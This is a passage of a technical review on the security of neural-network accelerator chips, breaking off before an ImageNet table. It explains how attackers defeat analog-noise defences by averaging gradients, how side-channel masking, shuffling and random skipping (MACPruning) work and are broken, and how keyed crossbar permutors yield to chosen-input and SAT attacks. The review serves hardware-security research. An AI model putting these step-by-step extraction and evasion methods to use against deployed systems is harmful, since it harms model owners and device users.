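$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_n\big[L(x,n)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(x,n_k)$$

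If the noise in a gradient entry is independent between runs and has a standard deviation of $\tau$ in a single run, averaging $K$ runs reduces the standard deviation to $\tau/\sqrt{K}$. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the entry's true value is half of $\tau$. A single run then gives the wrong sign 31% of the time, compared with 16% for the average of 4 runs and 2.3% for the average of 16. Because wrong signs cancel right ones, a PGD step based on one run achieves 38% of the ideal increase in the loss for entries of this size, and a step based on 16 runs achieves 95%.

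With 16 runs per step, a 30-step attack takes 480 runs of the chip per image, far fewer than the 10,000 that the Square attack allows in its standard setting.

The attacker has to average the gradients, not the recorded layer values. A ReLU's output is never negative, so its average over 16 runs is positive even if the unit was on in only one of them. In a proxy graph filled with averaged values, that unit would count as fully on. Averaging the gradients gives it the correct weight of one sixteenth.

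Ordinary PGD already averages out some of the noise, because each step uses a new run with new noise. In the example above, if the true gradient stayed the same for 30 steps, about 98% of such entries would move in the right direction more often than in the wrong one. This may be one reason noise that was redrawn repeatedly protected no better than fixed errors in the simulations by Lammie and colleagues.

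The preprint describes no deliberate averaging of gradients, so the experiment does not show how well the IBM chip would resist an attacker who averages them.

Averaging has limits on real hardware. It does not correct errors in the attacker's stand-in for the backward pass, such as an imperfect weight estimate, because those errors are the same in every run. Averaging out slow fluctuations requires measurements spread over a long time, during which the conductances drift. The final input also has to work in a noisy run, so even a well-made one may fail by chance.

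Noise can make an attack fail on some runs, but this is a small problem for an attacker who can try again. If an input fools the chip in half of all runs, and the noise is independent between runs, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 87.5%. An owner who wants consistent answers could run each input several times and average the scores, but this would also remove some of the noise meant to protect the network.

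### Attacks that use no gradient

Defenders of the claim that hardware noise protects a model can point out that attacks without gradients also became weaker. Lammie and colleagues tested two such attacks, Square and OnePixel, because obscuring a gradient should not affect them. Both succeeded less often on the chip than on the digital accelerator, and OnePixel did so even when the attacker ran it on the chip itself. Roy and colleagues saw their largest gains in accuracy against Square. On CIFAR-10, their 32 by 32 crossbar raised accuracy by an average of almost 50 percentage points across attack budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. They concluded that the hardware protects the model by changing the inference itself.

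This is not strong evidence that hardware noise protects a network, because the attackers could not search as well as on digital hardware. Roy and colleagues' attacker searched on an exact digital network, and the crossbar's advantage disappeared in a short test where the attacker queried the crossbar directly. Lammie and colleagues generated their Square attack inputs on a model of the chip rather than on the chip itself.

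The OnePixel attack on the chip is better evidence because the attacker queried the actual target. OnePixel uses no gradient, but noise can still disrupt its search because it compares candidates by their noisy scores. If one candidate is better by an amount equal to the standard deviation of a single score, the noise reverses their order 24% of the time. A candidate whose score is favorable by chance may also block better ones later. Averaging 16 runs per candidate would reduce the share of wrong comparisons to 0.2%, but the attack already needs a great many runs and would then need 16 times as many.

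The OnePixel results therefore rule out a bad gradient as the only cause of the chip's robustness, but the attack's search may still have failed because of noise. An attacker limited to a few thousand runs may well find an analog chip harder to fool in practice.

### Inputs made for another chip

If each chip has its own errors, an attacker who buys one chip may be unable to fool models running on others. Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021) tested this in simulation in *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*. The simulated chips differed in their analog-to-digital converters, whose thresholds shift by random amounts during manufacturing and then stay fixed. They estimated the shifts from 1,000 simulations of a circuit in a 40-nanometre process.

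These shifts lower accuracy, so the owner fine-tunes the model separately on each chip. The chip runs the forward pass, software computes the gradients and new weights, and the owner reprograms the memory. A hardware-in-the-loop attack uses almost the same procedure, but the gradient changes the image instead of the weights. One pass through the training data (250 batches of 200 images) recovered most of the lost accuracy. Each chip ends up with slightly different weights.

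The attacker had full knowledge of one chip and used the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest input change that produces a wrong answer. Accuracy on that chip fell to almost 0%. On other chips, the same kind of adversarial inputs left accuracy above 62% for a VGG-8 network and above 85% for a DenseNet-40, compared with about 92% for both networks in software. The converters' errors considerably protected the other chips but gave no useful protection to the one under attack.

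Huang and colleagues probably chose an attack that transfers poorly. It makes the smallest possible change to the input, so slightly different hardware can easily undo the misclassification. The same is true of the Square attack when it stops at the first misclassification. PGD uses the whole perturbation budget, so its inputs might transfer better.

An attacker could also account for the differences between chips by averaging gradients over several chips, or over many simulated ones with randomly drawn errors. This is again expectation over transformation, with $n_k$ now standing for the fixed errors of chip $k$. The attacker would look for an input that works on most chips, even if it works less well on any particular one. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attack. Even without it, their VGG-8 chips misclassified up to about a third of the images they would otherwise have classified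 correctly, which could be enough for an attacker who wants to fool many devices some of the time.

The protection also depends on large differences between chips. Huang and colleagues recommend a type of converter whose errors are larger because all its thresholds shift in the same direction. Chips with this converter lost more accuracy before fine-tuning and were harder to retrain.

### What the protection costs in accuracy

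The loss of accuracy depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the IBM chip was 4.1 percentage points less accurate than the original software network, but about 2.3 points less accurate than the simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights. Lammie and colleagues also ran two larger networks on their simulation of the chip. One classified photographs of plants and animals into 10,000 species, and the other was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which judged how two sentences relate. The simulated chip was less accurate than the digital accelerator by 0.6 points on the photographs and 0.7 points on the sentences, and attacks on it succeeded less often on both tasks.

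However, small errors provided little protection. With weight noise that lowered its accuracy by only 1 or 2.5 points, the CIFAR-10 network was much less robust than the chip. Weight noise alone had to lower accuracy by about 5 points to match the chip's robustness. Drift also traded accuracy for robustness. As the chip model's conductances drifted, attacks on it tended to succeed less often, but its accuracy on clean images fell.

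Crossbar errors reduce accuracy more in networks that already have a proven defence, adversarial training. Tao and colleagues found that networks trained on adversarial images lost an average of 10.3 points of accuracy on a 64 by 64 crossbar, compared with 6.4 points for ordinary networks. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 20.12 points. The errors caused larger deviations in the later layers of the adversarially trained networks, where deviations affect the answer most.

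An owner could get more robustness for a similar loss of accuracy by training against stronger attacks. Tao and colleagues' results for a small CIFAR-10 network allow a direct comparison. "Training budget" is the largest change to the images used in training, and the last three columns give accuracy under attack:

| Training budget | Hardware | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Square, 8/255 |
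|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Exact digital | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.20% | 57.14% |
| 2/255 | 64 × 64 crossbar | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% | 63.75% |
| 6/255 | Exact digital | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% | 58.77% |

Moving the first network to the crossbar lowered its clean accuracy by 8.57 points and raised its accuracy under the stronger PGD attack by 11.59 points. On digital hardware, training with a larger budget lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount but raised accuracy under that attack by 21.49 points. The crossbar gave higher accuracy only against the Square attack, and in every test the attacker computed the inputs as if the network ran on exact hardware. An attacker who accounted for the crossbar would probably reduce its accuracy further, while the digital results already reflect an attacker who knows the hardware.

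Some of the robustness of networks on analog chips comes from training. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained with simulated device errors to tolerate real ones. These networks resisted adversarial inputs better, even when the simulated errors differed from those in the test. Joksas and colleagues suggest that the simulated errors act like noise injection and regularise the network.

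Lammie and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary software, where the network they had retrained with noise was more robust than the original. A digital chip could run the retrained weights and keep this benefit, so the benefit should not be credited to analog hardware.

The evidence from Joksas and colleagues covers only a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, devices stuck at fixed values, and the fast gradient sign method. This single-step attack is weak, so it can make a defence look better than it is. In simulations reported in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021), crossbar errors gave about 4% more robustness against the single-step attack than QUANOS, a defence that stores different layers at different precisions. Against PGD, a multi-step attack, QUANOS was 18 to 22% better.

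### Other attacks

A chip's errors may affect other kinds of attack differently. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies photonic accelerators, which compute with light, and describes their errors as a built-in defence against attacks that flip bits of the stored weights. These attacks do not change the inputs, so the results do not show whether photonic chips resist adversarial inputs.

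The defence adds two mechanisms to the chip's natural errors. The first stores sensitive weights in a unary code, which represents a number by how many bits are set, so flipping one bit changes the number by only 1, compared with 128 for the leading bit of an ordinary 8-bit number. The second locks vulnerable weights after an attack. Together they kept accuracy close to normal in simulation while using less than 3% more memory.

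Hardware errors can also make a network less private. Sorrentino and colleagues attacked a simulated spiking network, using expectation over transformation to reconstruct images typical of a class, such as a person's face. They then added further hardware errors of different kinds and used a standard structural similarity index to measure how closely the reconstructions resembled real images.

Weight noise made the reconstructions worse. Shifts in the thresholds at which the network's units emit a pulse made the reconstructions up to 51.8% more similar to the training data at comparable accuracy. That was the largest relative increase across four datasets, not a typical one. Errors in the pulses themselves mostly lowered accuracy without consistently improving the reconstructions. An owner therefore cannot assume that a less accurate chip reveals less about its training data.

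Lammie and colleagues expect even the protection against adversarial inputs to shrink as devices and circuits improve and manufacturers get better at compensating for random errors. They suggest that designers could preserve it by choosing where noise occurs and how large it is, or by adding noise deliberately to other kinds of accelerator. This noise would reduce accuracy somewhat, so designers would have to compare it with other defences, such as training on adversarial images.

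## Hiding internal values from measurement

Designers can also keep a chip's arithmetic exact and try to stop attackers from learning anything useful from its power draw and emissions. In correlation power analysis, an attacker guesses a weight, uses the guess to predict a value inside the chip, and looks for signs of that value in the traces. A defence can randomise the value so that no prediction fits, which is called masking, or it can weaken the value's signal or scatter it over time, which is called hiding. Engineers developed both approaches for cryptographic chips.

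### Masking

Masking splits a number $x$ into two shares, $r$ and $x - r$, where $r$ is a new random number for every inference. The chip computes on the shares separately and never adds them during the computation. Suppose numbers run from 0 to 7 and wrap around, so that 3 − 5 gives 6. If $x$ is 3, the eight possible values of $r$ make the second share 3, 2, 1, 0, 7, 6, 5 or 4. If $x$ is 6, they make it 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 or 7. Every number from 0 to 7 comes up once in both cases, so the second share has the same distribution for every $x$. The first share is random and does not depend on $x$ either. More traces of one share do not help an attacker, because its average is 3.5 whatever $x$ is.

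Matrix products are easy to mask because they are linear:

$$W r + W(x - r) = W x$$

The chip multiplies twice and gets two shares of the correct result. ReLU is harder because applying it to each share separately can give the wrong result. In ordinary arithmetic, $x = 3$ and $r = 5$ give the shares 5 and −2. Applying ReLU to each gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 3. ReLU depends on the sign of $x$, but adding the shares to find the sign would put $x$ itself on a wire. The designer has to build a circuit that computes the sign from the shares bit by bit, and cover every intermediate result with fresh random bits.

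In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) built what they describe as the first such defence for neural networks. Their FPGA classified MNIST digits with a network whose weights and hidden-layer values were all −1 or +1. They assume an attacker who measures power, knows the inputs and the hardware design, and doesn't need the outputs. Their masked sign function passes a carry bit through a chain of 19 small lookup tables, each with its own random bit. Each class score is split into two shares, so to compare two scores the chip has to test whether $a_1 + a_2 \geq b_1 + b_2$ without computing either sum. It computes $a_1 - b_2$ and $a_2 - b_1$, which each combine shares of different scores, and reuses the sign function to check whether their total is positive.

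Ordinary arithmetic causes another problem, because numbers in a neural network do not wrap around. If a pixel has the value 200 and $r$ is a random number from 0 to 255, the second share, $200 - r$, is zero or positive 79% of the time. For a pixel of 20, it is zero or positive only 8% of the time, so the share's sign leaks information about the pixel's brightness. Dubey and colleagues left the sign bit unmasked and built its circuit in dual-rail logic, which produces every signal together with its complement so that about the same amount of switching occurs whatever the value. The balance was imperfect, and about 40,000 traces were enough to tell the two signs apart.

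A correlation attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but failed with 100,000 traces when they were on. The margin may be smaller for some parts of the circuit, since the researchers needed about 45,000 traces to attack the adders in the unprotected design.

A second-order attack, which combines information from both shares, broke the masked activation function with about 3,700 traces. For example, if a masked bit is 0, its two shares are either both 0 or both 1, so the chip handles either zero or two ones. If the bit is 1, the shares differ, and the chip always handles exactly one. The average is one in both cases, but the number of ones varies only when the bit is 0. An attacker can detect this difference by subtracting the average from the traces and squaring the result.

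Squaring also amplifies measurement noise. Once noise dominates, doubling it multiplies the number of traces needed by 16 in a second-order attack and by 4 in an ordinary one. Dubey and colleagues point out that their test board had little noise, so an attack on a product would probably need more than 3,700 traces. Combining masking with noise protects better than using either alone.

### What masking costs

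Masking multiplied the time for one classification by 2.3, from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, and the number of lookup tables by 2.7. *BoMaNet* (2020), by the same researchers, masked every operation, including the integer additions, which it broke down into XOR and AND gates. This design was only 3.5% slower than its unprotected version but took up 5.9 times the area.

Real circuits can undo masking through glitches. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so the gate may switch several times before it settles, and the power used by these extra switches can depend on both shares at once. A threshold implementation avoids this by using at least three shares and arranging the circuit so that no part of it receives all of them. To compute $x$ AND $y$ with three shares each, the designer builds three separate pieces:

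$$z_1 = x_2y_2 \oplus x_2y_3 \oplus x_3y_2$$
$$z_2 = x_3y_3 \oplus x_3y_1 \oplus x_1y_3$$
$$z_3 = x_1y_1 \oplus x_1y_2 \oplus x_2y_1$$

Together the three pieces contain all nine products, so $z_1 \oplus z_2 \oplus z_3$ is the correct answer. The first piece never receives $x_1$ or $y_1$, so a glitch in it cannot reveal $x$ or $y$. This requires nine AND operations instead of one, plus fresh random bits to keep the output shares evenly distributed.

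A group at MIT built such an accelerator in 2022. Zewe (2022), writing for the university's news office, says a smartwatch that analyses heart signals might need one. The chip splits each bit into three shares whose XOR is the original bit (Maji, 2022). According to *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, the design protects both the weights and the inputs. The chip occupies 0.159 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process. The protection adds 64% to the area and has an energy overhead of 5.5 times, which may matter more than the area on a battery-powered device.

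More shares protect against higher-order attacks, but the number of products grows with the square of the number of shares. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) also describes the overhead of masking as quadratic. Horvath and colleagues attacked an unmasked chip by exploiting its repeated use of each weight. On a masked chip, this reuse could let an attacker combine second-order evidence from many values.

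### Shuffling and garbled circuits

Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip performs multiplications or processes units in a new random order for each inference, so a given moment in the trace no longer corresponds to a particular weight. If an operation happens at a fixed moment in only a fraction $\hat p$ of the traces, an attacker who looks only at that moment needs $1/\hat p^2$ times as many traces. Shuffling 100 operations would therefore multiply the number of traces needed by 10,000. An attacker who adds up the measurements at all 100 moments needs only 100 times as many, because the sum always contains the wanted signal, along with 100 times the noise variance.

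*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) quotes a latency increase of 18% for one shuffled design, compared with 127% for masking. The masking figure follows from Dubey and colleagues' cycle counts. Shuffling adds less latency because the chip does the same work in a different order, whereas masking makes it do the work twice.

Garbled circuits offer stronger protection in principle but have much higher overhead. *XONN* (2019) explains the method, which lets two parties compute a function without showing each other their inputs. One party, the garbler, describes the function as a circuit of two-input gates and gives each wire two random strings, called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, the garbler encrypts the correct output label under each of the four combinations of input labels. The other party, the evaluator, has only one label per input wire, so it can decrypt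 only one of the four ciphertexts. It gets the gate's output label but does not learn whether that label stands for 0 or 1.

An accelerator that acts as the evaluator handles only these random strings. If the garbler chooses new labels for every inference, the same layer value appears as a different string each time, and an attacker's guess about a weight no longer predicts anything in the traces. Casalino and colleagues cite HWGN2, a 2022 design by Hashemi, Roy and others, as an application of this idea to side channels. This does not protect the garbler, which holds the mapping from labels to values. If the same chip did both jobs, an attacker could measure the garbling.

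The usual security proof assumes a semi-honest attacker, which *FOBNN* (2024) defines as one who follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything they observe. This definition includes someone who only records traces, but not someone who disturbs the chip to cause errors.

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND gates just to form the partial products. With 128-bit labels, the four encrypted rows of one gate occupy 64 bytes, so the tables for one multiplication occupy 4,096 bytes. A small network with a million multiplications would need about 4 gigabytes of new tables for every inference, before counting the additions. Refinements of the scheme halve the tables and remove them for XOR gates. XONN and FOBNN therefore use networks with binary weights, in which an XNOR gate (an XOR gate with its output inverted) replaces each multiplication.

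### Skipping multiplications at random

MACPruning, a defence by Ding and colleagues, exploits the fact that neural networks, unlike ciphers, tolerate missing input. It randomly drops some pixels of each image and skips the multiplications that use them. It does this only in the first layer, because an attacker who cannot recover that layer does not know the inputs of the next. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the order of the operations, chooses the inputs, and records the electromagnetic field of a microcontroller.

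Skipping has two effects on an attack. The later multiplications move to earlier moments in the trace, and the running sum contains different terms each time, so the attacker's predictions are often wrong. Suppose the chip keeps each pixel with probability $p$. For the weight in position $j$, Ding and colleagues calculate that the number of traces grows by a factor of

$$R = \frac{1}{p^2 \,\max(p,\,1-p)^{2(j-1)}}$$

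For $p = 0.5$, this is $4^j$, so the first weight needs 4 times as many traces as on an unprotected chip, and the fifth needs 1,024 times as many. If 1,000 traces are enough without protection, every weight from the fifth onwards needs more than a million, which the researchers regard as impractical. They measured how much the signal weakened, using 100,000 traces at a time, and the results agreed well with the formula.

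Dropping half the pixels would reduce accuracy on all but simple images, so the full version of the defence always keeps the most important pixels. In the main test, the chip always kept 40% of the pixels and kept each of the others with 50% probability. The accuracy of the image classifier MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.72% of its original value of 93.15%, and the computation took 0.61% longer. On two other classifiers, the accuracy loss was below 3% and the extra time was at most 2.23%, so the defence adds far less overhead than masking or shuffling.

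Ding and colleagues also considered a stronger attacker, who combines all the skipping patterns that put a given multiplication at the same moment. They think this would be very hard and calculate only a limit. For $p = 0.5$, their formula multiplies the number of traces needed for the $j$th weight by about $2\pi j$, so the protection grows linearly instead of exponentially. The 160th weight would need about 1,000 times as many traces, and the last of the 864 weights in MobileNetV2's first layer about 5,400 times as many. If the attack needed 1,000 traces without the protection, that last weight would need some 5 million, fewer than the 12 million that researchers simulated for the attack on a graphics processor.

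### How Double Strike defeats it

Both calculations assume that the attacker cannot tell which multiplications the chip skipped in a given inference. Casalino and colleagues showed that the traces contain this information. The program checks whether a pixel is important and, if it is not, whether to skip it. The answers determine which instructions the processor executes, and these differ in how long they take and in the shape of their power draw. An attacker can use these shapes to work out which multiplications were skipped in each trace. The attacker can then undo both effects by lining up the same multiplications across traces and predicting running sums with the correct terms.

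The original code was not public, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version for a microcontroller with the same type of processor core. The network's first layer had five units with 32 inputs each. They attacked seven weights per unit with up to 50,000 traces and repeated the experiment with five sets of random inputs:

| Set-up | Important weights recovered | Other weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
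| No protection | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| MACPruning, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, attacker identifies the skipped multiplications | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

Ding and colleagues' defence worked well against the attack it was designed for but hardly at all against the adapted one. The adapted attack recovered every weight but one, and that weight was not recovered without the defence either. The researchers were surprised to recover the others, because they had kept only the parts of each trace that belonged to important pixels. They found that this processor also leaks a weight during the multiplication after the one that uses it.

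For each weight, Casalino and colleagues supplied the correct values of the earlier ones, which helped the attacker because errors could not spread from one weight to the next. They did the same when testing the unprotected chip, so the comparison between the rows is fair.

Rewriting the program without branches may not be enough. Casalino and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a skipped multiplication would still look different from one the chip carries out. An attacker could then find the important pixels by looking for those the chip never skips. If the chip keeps each of the other pixels half the time, the chance that any given one appears in all of 30 traces is about one in a billion, so the attacker would need very few correctly sorted traces to recover the whole map. The researchers conclude that the weakness stems from the special treatment of important pixels.

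Treating all pixels alike would probably not make the defence work either, because an attacker who can see which multiplications the chip skipped can still predict each running sum correctly. Casalino and colleagues propose no fix. The chip could perform a dummy multiplication in place of each skipped one, but it would then do the work that skipping was meant to avoid, and the dummies would have to be indistinguishable from real multiplications in the trace.

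### Misleading a learned classifier

Some attackers train a neural network to read a model's architecture from power traces. A defender can also use adversarial inputs to make that network err. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) does this by adding small, calculated disturbances to the chip's power draw. In the paper, the attacker is a tenant on a shared cloud FPGA who measures power with a sensor built from the chip's own logic. The victim runs an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia on the same FPGA.

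The defender records traces of the protected model and computes a disturbance $\Delta t$ that maximises the attacker's error:

$$\arg\max_{\Delta t}\; L\big(f(T + \Delta t),\, M\big)$$

Here $T$ is the trace, $M$ the true architecture and $f$ the attacker's classifier. The defender does not know $f$, so it calculates the disturbance on a surrogate classifier and relies on it transferring to $f$, as attackers do with adversarial images. Small oscillating circuits on the FPGA then draw the extra power at the calculated moments. In a second version, the defender first searches for an architecture that performs badly at the task, then chooses a disturbance that leads the attacker to recover that architecture.

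In this formula, the attacker's classifier is fixed before the defender chooses the disturbance. An attacker who learns about the defence can reverse the order by running their own networks with the same kind of disturbance, recording the traces and retraining the classifier on them. This adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but not immune. A defender who recomputed the disturbance against the retrained classifier could therefore cause errors again, so the outcome would depend on who adapted last.

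A classifier can learn a fixed disturbance more easily than a random one, but a random one tends to average out over repeated measurements. The defence should work against a classifier trained on undisturbed traces, but there is little reason to rely on it against one trained with the defence switched on. Hiding the architecture matters less than hiding the weights, since guessing a common architecture worked nearly as well, on average, as recovering the real one in tests by Maia and colleagues.

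### Added noise on an in-memory chip

The masked designs described here are all digital. A crossbar could multiply both shares, because its multiplication is linear, but each share spans the full range of numbers even when $x$ is small. Rounding and read noise would then be larger relative to the result. Adding noise to the power supply is simpler because it does not change the computation.

*ARMOR-IMC* (Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi, 2026) simulates an attacker who measures the total power of an analog chip with magnetic memory during inference. The chip drew about 4.7 watts while running a three-layer network that classified MNIST digits with 69% accuracy. The average power for each of the ten digits ranged from 4.60 to 4.68 watts. The researchers measure leakage as the standard deviation of power across inputs, which was about 0.059 watts.

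The researchers first tried moving weights to other parts of the arrays, which they also did to protect the network from faulty devices, but this didn't change the leakage. They then added enough power for each input to make the total the same for all inputs. This cut the measured leakage by more than 96%, but it requires knowing in advance how much power each input would draw. In the version they recommend, a switched resistor draws a random extra 0.2 to 0.4 watts during each inference, which increases power use by 6.5%.

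This noise is weak. A uniform random number between 0.2 and 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.058 watts, almost exactly the same as the variation between inputs that it is supposed to hide. Its mean of 0.3 watts is a constant offset, which does not affect a correlation. If the attacker measures the same input 100 times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 0.006 watts, far below the variation between inputs.

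The published results support this. With the noise on, power ranged from 4.79 to 4.97 watts for digit 0 and from 4.93 to 5.12 watts for digit 1. The overlap covers only about a fifth of each range, though Chowdhury and colleagues call it substantial. If readings are spread evenly, a single one would distinguish these two digits about four times out of five. The researchers did not try a correlation attack, so the simulation does not show how many more traces an attacker would need. By the usual rule, noise as strong as the signal's variation would increase the number of traces only modestly, and hiding the signal well would take many times more power.

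### Attackers who do not depend on traces

Even if a chip hides its traces perfectly, an attacker can still train a surrogate on its outputs alone. Ding and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model, along with bus snooping and fault injection. For an attacker who wants adversarial inputs, hiding the traces removes the advantage that recovered weights or measured class scores have over an ordinary surrogate. That advantage shrinks as the surrogate improves, so an attacker with plenty of similar training data may lose little.

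Masking, shuffling and random skipping also depend on random numbers that the attacker can neither predict nor stop. Only 200 traces were enough to break the design of Dubey and colleagues when its random numbers were switched off. A passive attacker cannot disable the random number generator, but someone with full control of the chip might.

Shuffling, added noise and misleading disturbances do not prevent an attacker from reading layer values directly, because the values remain in place. Masking helps a little because it splits each value into two shares that add up to it. A probe on one wire picks up only one share, which is random, so the attacker has to read both shares in the same inference. An attacker who controls the driver software can copy both and add them.

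## Making probed values useless to the attacker

Hiding a chip's power draw does not stop an attacker who probes its wires or reads its memory cells. Some designers therefore assume that an attacker will obtain the values, and use a secret key to make them useless or add a circuit that reacts when someone exploits them. Papers on such defences tend to mix three aims: keeping the weights secret, proving who owns a stolen model, and preventing adversarial inputs. A defence may achieve one without helping with the others. For example, a watermark may help an owner in a dispute over a copied model, but an attacker can compute the same gradients from the copy with or without it.

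The designers of the defences discussed here did not test any of them against a hardware-in-the-loop attack, so how well the defences would resist one has to be inferred from how they work.

### Scrambling the rows of a crossbar

*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) puts a circuit called a keyed permutor in front of the array. The array holds its rows in a scrambled order, and the permutor uses the key to send each input to the row that holds its weights. Someone who reads the conductances without the key gets the right weights attached to the wrong inputs.

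The key rearranges rows in groups of three, and Rahman and Burleson put the number of possible keys at about $2^{109}$. This matches an array of 128 rows with 42 independent groups, since each group has six possible orders and $6^{42} \approx 2^{109}$. If the circuit works this way, an attacker who knows the groups and can test them one at a time needs to check only 252 cases.

In circuit simulations of a 256 by 128 array in a 45-nanometre process, the security circuits raised power by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%, and lowered the column currents by 8.8%. The permutor increased the number of transistors by 2.34%. Rahman and Burleson do not report classification accuracy because the simulated arrays held preset weights instead of trained ones. They also did not run an attack. They recommend changing the key from time to time. Each change would require reprogramming the array, because the order of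 the rows has to match the key.

### Where the probes are

Whether the key helps depends on where the attacker measures. The least-squares fit that Lammie and colleagues used estimates whatever linear map lies between the two points where the attacker records values. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a key that swaps the inputs. (A row of the crossbar corresponds to a column of the matrix here.) The true matrix $W$ and the stored matrix $S$ are

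$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without noise, two runs are enough to determine the matrix:

| Input before the permutor | Voltages on the rows | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |

An attacker who records the outputs and the inputs before the permutor fits $W$. The key adds no protection in this case, because the permutation happens between the two probes and the fit includes it. An attacker who records the row voltages instead of those inputs fits $S$.

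The scrambled matrix $S$ misleads an attacker who wants to raise the first output relative to the second. The true gradient of the difference is (4, −1), but $S$ gives (−1, 4). If the attacker follows $S$ and changes each input by 0.1, the first input falls and the second rises. This lowers the difference by 0.5, while the correct step would have raised it by 0.5.

A designer could scramble the columns too, which Rahman and Burleson do not propose. If $P$ is the permutation in front of the array and $Q$ the one that restores the order of the outputs, the layer computes $W = QSP$, and the attacker's estimate depends on both probes:

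| Input probe | Output probe | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Before $P$ | After $Q$ | $W$ |
| After $P$ | After $Q$ | $QS$, with the inputs scrambled |
| Before $P$ | Before $Q$ | $SP$, with the outputs scrambled |
| After $P$ | Before $Q$ | $S$, with both scrambled |

Even an attacker with both probes inside can often undo the scrambling. In the first layer, the attacker knows the values before the permutor because they chose the image. The permutor moves these values without changing them, so if three inputs are 5, 2 and 9, and the rows receive 9, 5 and 2, a single run reveals the order. Zeros and repeated values require more runs, but with chosen inputs, seven are enough for 128 rows. The attacker numbers the inputs from 0 to 127 in binary and, for each run, switches on the inputs that have a 1 in a different binary digit. The on-off pattern that a row receives over the seven runs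 is the binary number of its input.

In deeper layers, the attacker can match one array's outputs, after the nonlinearity, with the values that arrive at the next array's rows. The resulting copy may have its hidden units in a different order, but this does not change its gradient with respect to the image. The permutor also does not affect Merkel's power measurement, because each input still drives the same set of conductances and draws the same current.

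Shuffling the order of additions has a similar limit. *PermuteV* (2025) describes a processor that does this to hide weights from electromagnetic measurement, and notes that the final sum is the same in every order. An attacker who knows all but one of the weights should therefore always be able to attack the remaining one.

To hinder a hardware-in-the-loop attack, a chip has to scramble every value the attacker can probe, using a key that the attacker cannot work out by comparing scrambled values with true ones. An attacker can work out a fixed permutation this way, but not the key of a good cipher, because encrypted numbers have no linear relation to the originals. However, an analog array cannot multiply encrypted numbers, so the chip has to decrypt them first, which puts the true values on some wire where the attacker could probe them. The permutor is still useful against a thief who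 reads the conductances but cannot run the chip with its key.

### Finding the key by elimination

A long key does not protect a circuit if each test rules out a large share of the possible keys. Chip designers learned this from logic locking, in which a circuit computes the right function only with the right key. *A TRAP for SAT* (2025) reports that the satisfiability (SAT) attack has "largely defeated" locking as a protection for chips made in untrusted factories. The attack uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that meet a list of logical conditions.

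According to *UNTANGLE* (2021), the attacker needs a reverse-engineered plan of the locked circuit and a working chip that contains the correct key. A solver compares two copies of the plan to find an input on which two keys give different outputs. The attacker feeds this input to the working chip, discards every key that gives the wrong output, and repeats the search with the remaining keys.

In the two-by-two example, the attacker has read $S$ from the memory but does not know whether the key swaps the inputs. The input (1, 1) doesn't help, because the output would be (4, 1) either way. The input (1, 0) would give (1, 2) without a swap and (3, −1) with one. The chip returns (3, −1), so the attacker learns from one query that the key swaps the inputs.

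Some attacks on locked circuits use queries to eliminate wrong keys. Designers can resist them by making each wrong key fail on very few inputs, so that each query eliminates only one key. A permutor lacks this protection because a wrong row order gives wrong outputs for most inputs, so a single query can eliminate many wrong orders.

Sorrentino and colleagues cite *CiMSAT* (2024) by Jianfeng Wang, Huazhong Yang, Shuwen Deng and Xueqing Li, which applies this approach to compute-in-memory architectures, using SAT analysis to attack their defences. On an analog chip, read noise might cause an attacker who required an exact match to discard the correct key. The attacker could largely avoid this by choosing inputs for which the candidate keys would produce very different outputs.

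### Encrypting a few weights

Non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power, so a thief can read the weights of a chip that is switched off. Encrypting all of them is slow, because the chip has to rewrite every cell before it can start work. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2019) describes a scheme that changes only the weights that matter most.

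The method encrypts a network by applying an adversarial attack to its own weights. The designer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, selects up to 20 or 30 weights per layer with the largest gradients, and shifts each by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The list of positions and directions is the key, which decryption uses to reverse the shifts. In a ResNet-18, a shift of 0.1 kept the altered weights within the normal range, where a thief would find them hard to spot, while a shift of 0.5 made many of them stand out.

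Unlike most work on protecting weights, the study also tested adversarial inputs. The researchers computed them with the single-step fast gradient sign method, at a strength of 0.05, from the encrypted weights and from the true ones. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet:

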